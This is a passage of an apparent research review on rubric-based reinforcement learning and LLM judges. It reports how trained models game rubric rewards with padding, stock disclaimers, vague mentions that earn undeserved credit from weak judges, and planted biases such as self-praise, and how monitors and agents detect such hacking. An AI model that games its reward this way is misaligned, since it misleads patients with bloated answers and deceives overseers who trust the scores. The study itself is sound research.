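| Two of three judges agree | 432 | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| All three judges agree | 255 | 91.4% | 84.7% |

Under the two-of-three rule, the comparisons with and without the rubric gave opposite winners on 312 of the 432 questions. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

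In the rubric-free comparison, each judge also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The judges saw every pair in both orders, which cancels out any preference for the answer shown first. The ratings below are averages over the three judges, so they don't depend on a tie rule.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
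| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges scored the trained model higher on completeness, the only measure that improved, but lower overall. Gemini 3 Pro's scores showed the smallest gain in completeness (+0.58) and the largest overall decline (−1.39), while Claude Opus 4.6's showed a gain of 1.27 and a decline of 0.74.

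### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the balance between presence-based and absence-based criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the remainder unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

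The last column of the breakdown by type shows how much each type contributed to the total rise of 13.5 points in the score. Each contribution is the type's weight multiplied by its change.

| What the criterion asks for | Weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
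| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Correctness that the judge must check | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Avoidance of something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Disclaimers made up a twelfth of the weight but more than a fifth of the gain, presumably because a model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to nearly any answer. But specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, contributed the most, so a good part of the gain was medical content the rubric writer wanted.

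The 90.2% figure somewhat overstates the pressure to add material. It includes the style criteria, and an answer can meet some of these, such as "uses clear, jargon-free language", without getting longer. Without the style criteria, facts and disclaimers account for about 79% of the weight, so the rubric still rewards adding material far more than leaving it out.

The answers grew accordingly, from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. To see whether the growth was linked to the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same 500 questions at eight checkpoints. Answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their question also tended to be longer than usual (a correlation of 0.53). Absence-based criteria showed no such relationship (−0.01).

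### More claims and more false claims

Longer answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the total and incorrect factual claims in answers to 200 of the questions at each checkpoint. Their counts suggest that false claims increased because the model made more claims overall, not because training made it less careful with facts.

| Criteria met | Correlation with number of claims | With number of false claims | With share of claims that are false |
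|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As answers met more of the presence-based criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't rise. Meeting more absence-based criteria was associated with a slightly lower error rate. These correlations are modest and don't establish causation.

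If a tenth of the claims in an answer are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two false ones, and an answer with 55 contains five or six. A patient who acts on everything in the longer answer is worse off, even though each claim is just as reliable. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar result. After training with a rubric reward, its model gave much longer answers and failed about 2% more of the criteria that forbid making things up, even though its overall score on a benchmark rose from 22.8 to 24.6.

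The pattern disappears if one pools the answers to all the questions, because some questions are harder than others. Here is an invented case with two questions:

| Question | Criteria met, before and after training | False claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50%, then 65% | 1, then 2 |
| Hard | 20%, then 35% | 4, then 5 |

For each question, the score and the number of false claims rose together. But across all four answers, higher scores went with fewer false claims (correlation about −0.7), because the hard question had both lower scores and more false claims. This is Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid it by subtracting each question's average before calculating the correlations. A developer who only checked whether high-scoring answers contain fewer false claims could wrongly conclude that raising the score reduces them.

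### The same test on physician-written rubrics

HealthBench is a fairer test in that the model never trained on its rubrics. Its rubrics also favour presence-based criteria less heavily, giving them 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and its benchmark score rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

The reversal persisted but was much weaker. Under the two-of-three rule, which left 718 questions, the judges preferred the trained model on 67.8% of questions with the rubric and the base model on 56.7% without it. When all three judges had to agree, which left 391 questions, the figures were 66.5% and 61.6%. Completeness rose by 0.84, while conciseness fell by 1.38, factual correctness by 0.42 and the overall rating by only 0.24.

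The loss in overall quality was greatest in the run whose answers grew the most:

| Questions and training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| HealthBench, strong | 1.7 times | −0.24 |
| Science, strong | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The medical and science rows use only GPT-5.4's ratings, while the HealthBench row averages all three judges. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons. Length can't be the whole explanation, since training with the weak judge in science did more damage than training with the strong judge in medicine, even though the answers grew less in length. A weak judge also gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, which probably lowers quality in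 other ways.

### How much depends on the rubric-free judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a repeat run might give different numbers. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this concern by repeating the experiment with the same base model and medical questions but a different training judge. The trained model won 3.1% of comparisons with the base model, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. That length is close to the 2,000-token limit, so some answers may have been cut off, which would have hurt them further. In science, the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons, almost the same as in the original experiment.

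However, the two teams gave the rubric-free judge the same instructions, which favour short answers. Conciseness is one of the five scales, and the relevance scale also penalises padding. The correctness scale is based on the number of errors, with 5 for one or two wrong claims, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. In the invented example above, the answer with 55 claims would therefore drop from 5 to 1 with no change in its error rate. The judge is also told to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one.

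A judge who has worked through these instructions is likely to give a long answer a low overall rating. The five changes in the medical run average −0.79, but the four other than conciseness average only −0.26. The result could still reflect users' preferences, since they may well dislike padding and false claims as much as the instructions imply. But the instructions fix in advance how much these faults count, and only evidence from users can show whether that weighting is right.

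Ryu and colleagues also show how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. They trained several models with partial remedies for padding and judged some of them again using instructions from Rezaei and colleagues (2025). One of these models won 20.7% of medical comparisons with the base model under the original instructions and 88.6% under the alternative ones. Its answers averaged 6,748 characters, longer than those of the trained model in the original experiment. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results under the alternative instructions for the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so it is unclear whether the reversal would hold.

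The choice of judge can matter as much as the instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with three repeat runs for each and no KL penalty. Two judges, given no rubric, then chose between the 4B model's answers from before and after training. They compared the answers on usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and needless length. The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

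| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges confirm the reversal. In science, they reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, and in writing, both overwhelmingly prefer the trained model. So training against rubrics doesn't make answers worse in general, and a single model's verdict is weak evidence of what users would prefer.

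None of these experiments had people choose between the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their reference judges with medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer meets a given criterion, not on which of two answers would be better for a patient.

### Whether the missing criteria are the cause

If rubrics fail because they give too little weight to what an answer should avoid, then increasing that weight should help. Ryu and colleagues tested this in two ways. They had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. In a separate run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring all claims to be correct and one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary.

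Neither change helped much. The trained model won 8.5% of medical comparisons against the base model with the heavier weights and 4.3% with the general criteria, compared with 3.1% with the ordinary reward. Its answers stayed above 8,000 characters in both cases.

One possible reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all sixteen answers contain some padding, they all fail a criterion that demands none, and the least padded answer gets no more credit than the worst. Ryu and colleagues got a much larger effect from a reward that splits each answer into sentences and takes account of the share that are both necessary and correct, because removing even one sentence can change that reward. This version won 68.0% of comparisons with answers averaging 3,533 characters, and it lost only about three points of rubric score compared with ordinary training. The reward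 measures much the same qualities as the evaluation, so some of that improvement was to be expected. Still, the result suggests that the rubric did overlook padding and that adding one more yes-or-no item was the wrong way to fix it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to summing the criteria, which lets points for easy criteria make up for missing a critical one, as in the bicarbonate example. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless rephrasing. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because only the edited text differed.

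Training the 4B model with a rubric that rewards completeness raised its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. In one case, the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

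The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts were combined. When an answer had to meet every criterion in a related group to get any credit for that group, the physician-consensus score ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the full list and gave one overall rating, the method that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, the score ended at 36.7. Adding up the verdicts therefore explains part of the decline. But the single rating involved no addition and still left the model more than 17 points below where it started. Something else must explain most of the decline, and criteria missing from the list remain a good candidate.

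The same work argues that length is not the cause, because halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter and left the physician-consensus score almost unchanged, at 27.1. That conclusion seems too strong, because the trained model had been writing four times as much as the base model, and its shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's. This much trimming didn't help, but the test leaves open what would happen if answers stayed at the base model's length.

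These experiments also suggest when training on the rubric starts to make answers worse. In a set of repeat runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physician-consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps and to 23.8 by step 300. If the rubric improved these answers at first, that period ended before the first measurement. A strong KL penalty prevented the decline, but only by keeping the model close to its starting scores on both measures. Mahmoud and colleagues have proposed a signal for when to stop training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries hiding a random part of the rubric at each step.

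### Experts who preferred the trained model

The best human evidence suggests the opposite. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, to write research plans. Language models read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. A frozen copy of the original model judged the plans during training.

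The team then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89.

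| Question put to the experts | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer needless steps? | 36.4% |

The experts thought the trained model's plans were better overall but harder to carry out. So the qualities most like user-facing criteria got worse, as in the medical experiments, but here the experts considered the gain in substance worth it.

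In early trials, Goel and colleagues found that training made the plans much longer, which they attributed to longer plans covering more criteria and to length bias in judges. They therefore subtracted one point from the reward if a plan exceeded 750 words, but did not limit the length of the model's reasoning. Since a perfect rubric score is also one point, a plan over the limit could never earn more than zero.

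### What could explain the difference

The length cap is the most obvious explanation. Under a fixed limit, a model can cover more criteria only by writing more concisely or dropping something else, and the experts never had to choose between a short plan and one several times as long. But a cap limits only length, and Goel and colleagues noticed that plans from later in training contained more superfluous detail even though the cap still applied.

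They also stopped early, using the model from step 100, because after about 120 steps the training judge's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores stopped tracking them. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint of a run lasting about 475 steps. Steps differ in size between the two experiments, but the medical model was probably optimised considerably more.

The criteria were also harder to satisfy with a passing mention. To earn credit for an item, the relevant part of a plan had to be specific, well justified, free of obvious flaws and no more costly than necessary, among other requirements. In a test with a smaller model, three model judges preferred plans trained with these extra requirements to plans trained without them in 69.1% of comparisons. But the requirements did not make the plans simpler. The same judges found them more feasible only 28.6% of the time,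 despite the rule about cost and effort. Goel and colleagues suspect that the training judge was bad at recognising needless complexity.

The evaluators' instructions may also explain some of the gap. The experts answered two questions about coverage and thoroughness and none about length, whereas the model judges of medical plans were asked to rate conciseness and warned about long lists. Model judges also disagreed about the same kinds of plans. For machine-learning goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model 80.0% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51.8%. For medical research goals, which no human expert assessed, Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the trained model only 28.5% of the time.

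Finally, the readers wanted different things. A researcher choosing a plan for months of work has good reason to want every confounder listed and will spend 45 minutes checking, while a parent whose baby has a fever needs to know whether to go to hospital. None of these experiments varies the reader while keeping the model, rubric and length limit the same, so they can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the reader.

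## Tests of judges for grading errors and length bias

A judge can award points that an answer hasn't earned, however good the rubric is. Some researchers test for these errors without training a model, by showing judges pairs of answers with a known difference. Others train a policy against a flawed judge and measure how much of the rise in score comes from the flaws.

### Padding an answer and cutting one

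Length bias is the best-known error of this kind. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that found model judges favoured longer answers. These findings led some benchmark designers to adjust their scores for length. But a judge that usually picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers often contain more information.

Two edits help to separate the explanations. Padding an answer adds words but no content, so a judge that responds to content should rate the two versions equally or prefer the original. Cutting an answer removes both content and words, so the same judge should prefer the full version. A judge biased towards length picks the longer text both times, so it would get a perfect score on the cutting test. That test is therefore useful mainly for checking that a judge that resists padding doesn't just prefer short answers.

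Soumik ran both tests on five judges in spring 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. For the cutting test, Soumik trimmed 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

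| Judge | Padding score, plain instructions | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning plus criteria | Full answer preferred to cut one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

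(The last column uses the plain instructions.)

With plain instructions, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised padding, yet both almost always detected when a cut had removed content. Length bias therefore varies between model judges, so developers have to test the judge they use.

The samples are small, though. A judge that chose at random on each of 50 pairs would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 95% of the time. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which is better evidence that it lacked a strong length bias than that it disliked long answers. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every verdict by actual length, but the longer answer in those pairs had not been padded.

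The judges' instructions also affected length bias. GPT-4o's and Claude's choices both shifted towards longer answers when Soumik asked them to reason step by step before choosing. All five judges favoured longer answers under the most elaborate instructions, which added five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity. These results are a concern for rubric training, where the judge typically writes an explanation with each verdict. However, a general bias towards length has less scope to affect the verdict when a judge decides whether an answer meets one criterion than when it chooses between two whole answers.

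Formatting influenced the verdicts more than length did. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. Four of the five favoured the Markdown version, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A policy trained against one of those four judges could raise its score by adding headings and bullet points.

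### Reward models that mark down long answers

Developers have tried to remove length bias, and some seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a solution can become much longer and stay correct.

Each question had a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A small language model then rewrote the correct solutions at greater length, bringing their average to 477 words. The test measured how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length had no influence, this rate would be the same for the short and long versions.

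| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long | Correct solution long, after removing the length signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% came from favouring long answers, not from checking arithmetic. The four newer models had the opposite bias. When the correct solution was long, AllenAI's model scored a shorter wrong one higher 44% of the time. The developers of the AllenAI and Skywork models had curated their training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced a bias against them.

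The test shows that length can outweigh correctness, but not how strongly these models favour the shorter of two correct answers, because it never compared the short correct solution directly with the long one. Some of the long rewrites may also have contained new mistakes, in which case a lower score would be fair.

The last column of the table makes that explanation less likely. Fein and colleagues took a reward model's internal representations of the long and short correct solutions and averaged each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that roughly encodes length. They then removed each answer's component in that direction before the model computed its score. If $h$ is the representation and $p$ the direction, scaled to length 1, the model uses

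$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models, which suggests that the gap came from something the long versions had in common rather than from scattered mistakes. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A reward model that penalises length can also do harm. A policy trained against it might leave out the steps that let a pupil follow the solution, and a developer checking only for padding would not notice.

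### Detail mistaken for quality

Length may also be a proxy for another feature that judges favour more. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one case, the question was what a park was called. One answer correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the name.

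To measure this tendency, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. As a judge, GPT-4o then agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. Splitting the pairs by length instead gave a gap of 32.9 points.

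Zou and colleagues then repeated the measurement on answers of nearly equal length.

| Judge | Informativeness gap (points) | Gap with lengths equalised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Most of the gap remained, so correcting for length would not have fixed these judges. The problem did not show in the benchmark's overall accuracy figures because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of its pairs. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, accuracy fell from over 65% to around 55%, not far above guessing.

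The instructions may be partly responsible, since they listed depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy. But the human annotators had the same instructions and still rejected the invented park name. One partial remedy was to have the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a single reference and compare the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on the difficult pairs from 26.3% to 45.3%.

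The effect is probably not the same size in medical text, where there is no image for the judge to neglect, but it may well be in the same direction. A judge that credits detail without checking it adds to the pressure towards longer answers from a rubric that lists facts, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two made an answer longer.

### How training exploits grading errors

An audit measures a judge's error rate on answers that nobody wrote to exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge in their experiments and compared its grades with the majority verdict of three reference judges. Before any training, it wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and wrongly withheld credit on 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively. These rates can change during training because the policy learns to write answers that earn undeserved points.

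To follow this process, Mahmoud and colleagues define an *exploitation rate*. They save a checkpoint every 25 training steps and have it answer the same 300 test questions. For each criterion $k$ of question $i$, with weight $w_{i,k}$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it now. Otherwise each is 0. The rate is

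$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}},$$

which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that every reference judge rejects.

Take an invented rubric for the question about ibuprofen and food:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last checkpoint | Credited now | Reference judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends taking it with food | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
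| Gives the maximum daily dose | 5 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Advises stopping if the stomach hurts | 4 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains the risk to the kidneys | 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Mentions blood thinners | 3 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a combined weight of 12. The reference judges unanimously reject only the dose criterion, which has a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. The kidney criterion doesn't count as an error even though two of the three judges reject it. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 8/12, or 67%. The published rates are therefore cautious estimates. The training score rises from 0.25 to 0.85, while a score that gives credit only when all three reference judges agree rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

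In the actual experiments, the rate rose under the weak judge and stayed roughly level under the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B:

| Subject | Weak judge, first checkpoint | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The pattern seems to hold for larger models too. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge on medical questions, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

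The 65% rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the final score was false. The rate can also rise without any increase in false credit. If every 25 steps added 39 points of false credit while genuine new credit fell from 61 points to 21, the rate would rise from 39% to 65%. Genuine progress did stall, which probably explains part of the rise. By the reference judges' marks, the weak-judge medical run improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, although the training judge's marks kept rising.

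HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. Training with the weak judge raised the model's score from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but further training lowered it to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The remaining errors under the strong judge are harder to interpret, because the three reference judges may sometimes be wrong when they reject credit it gave. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. In medicine, the strong judge scored 80.2, the reference judges between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3, so the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the reference judges did. The experts were marking different answers against different rubrics, so this comparison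 can't show how often the reference judges were wrong to reject credit.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but none of the three reference judges did. A language model described the reason for each mistake in one sentence, and another model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples below are invented because the published descriptions leave out the subject matter.

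| Kind of error | Share of cases | Example criterion | Text that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Recommends taking ibuprofen with food and stopping if stomach pain develops" | "Take it with food." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "States that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" | "Ask your doctor first if you have kidney disease." |
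| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | "States the maximum daily dose without a prescription" | "Be careful not to exceed the maximum daily dose." |

The judge's most common error is giving credit when an answer meets only part of a requirement, even though its instructions say that every part must be met. All three errors reward an answer for mentioning a subject without dealing with it properly, which helps explain why merely naming a checklist item raised the reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A policy that writes a vague sentence on every likely topic will collect many such points, and its answers will get longer.

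The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type hardly differed between judges, between subjects, or from early to late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking text against criteria, rather than weaknesses particular to one model. If so, splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria could help by removing the opportunity for the most common error.

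In the same comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B was far more lenient still. It wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly denied credit for only 1.0%. Goel and colleagues used a model of that name as their training judge. Experts still preferred the trained policy's plans, perhaps because stricter instructions and early stopping limited the harm.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several judge errors occur at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so it is hard to say when hacking starts or what causes it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

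$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score against the rubric. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not, and $\alpha$, which sets the size of the bonus, was 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 and self-praise would receive 1.1, more than a perfect answer without self-praise. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

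They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Each run had one of four planted biases, which added a reward bonus for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the planted feature appeared in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and took the most common result.

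Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, and it started anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
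| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied good answers before hacking began. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if its unbiased score was above 0.5. If a phrase appears in half of the good answers (odds of 1 to 1) and 40% of the others (odds of 2 to 3), the odds ratio is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

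Within each task, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that because training reinforces whole answers, a feature that tends to come with good answers spreads along with them, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. By the same reasoning, training works against a feature that tends to come with poor answers. The relationship also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

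Six runs can't rule out other explanations. Self-praise started late in both tasks, and it may have been rare at first. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why the VerInstruct run with blessing phrases and the HealthBench run with a fixed format showed no hacking.

Once hacking began, it seemed to spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. In five runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

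The planted biases also reduced what the model learned. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with the bonus for particular words, 43.2 with the bonus for blessing phrases, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, which was below its starting score. Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, was less sensitive. The model trained to add blessing phrases scored 10.7 on it, against 10.6 for the one trained without a planted bias, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have missed the problem.

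These figures show what a strong bias can do, but they don't measure the damage from a natural one, because a bonus worth half of a perfect rubric score is probably much larger than most judges' real preferences.

### Length as a shortcut

None of the planted biases concerned length, but the findings suggest how a length bias would behave under a rubric that rewards completeness. Longer answers tend to meet more of such a rubric's criteria, as they did in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. A bonus for length would therefore go to many of the answers that training already favours, so hacking would start early, on Wang and colleagues' account. It should then spread quickly, because writing more is easier for a language model than keeping to a strict format.

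Exploiting length bias would also be harder to detect. A blessing phrase raises the biased score but not the unbiased rubric score, so the two visibly diverge. Extra length can raise both, so the unbiased score might keep rising while the answers became worse for the reader. The method used to date the other hacks would then have little divergence to detect.

The same experiments suggest that length may have been changing anyway. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents the training logs, without the unbiased scores, and asked them to find when hacking began and what form it took. The best agent's estimate of when it began was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which checked fixed samples one step at a time, found nothing in three of the runs. In four of the six runs, at least one agent named growing length or wordiness as the hack, although the bonus was for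 something else. These labels are the agents' interpretations, not measurements of length, and might be mistaken. Alternatively, the supposedly unbiased judge and its rubric might have been rewarding length all along.

### What a better judge fixes

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge removed most of the undeserved credit and stopped the exploitation rate from climbing. Better judges cost more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones, but a good judge doesn't have to be the largest available. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference majority on about 90% of verdicts in both subjects, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B.

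Switching to the better judge had less effect on length. It prevented about two-fifths of the growth in length for medical answers and a little over half for science answers, although these are rough fractions from single training runs.

The remaining growth could come from the rubric or from a length bias in the strong judge. None of the audits above tested GPT-OSS-120B for such a bias. A test could pad an answer without adding content, regrade it against the same rubric and count the verdicts that change. If none changed, the rubric would be the more likely cause. Even a judge that applied the rubric without error would give full marks to the twenty-item answer, however tiring it is to read.

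## User studies of length, completeness and satisfaction

In the twenty-item example, we assumed that every extra item burdens the reader. If users don't mind reading more, a policy that writes longer answers to satisfy a rubric may be giving them what they want, and the model judges that marked those answers down may be wrong. User studies have produced conflicting results on this, partly because participants compare two answers in some studies and use a single answer in others.

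### What caregivers valued

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 US caregivers of children under 18. The researchers compiled 40 questions about common childhood infections, had medical experts at a children's hospital check them, and had GPT-4o answer each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, and wrote comments. This gave 1,146 evaluations.

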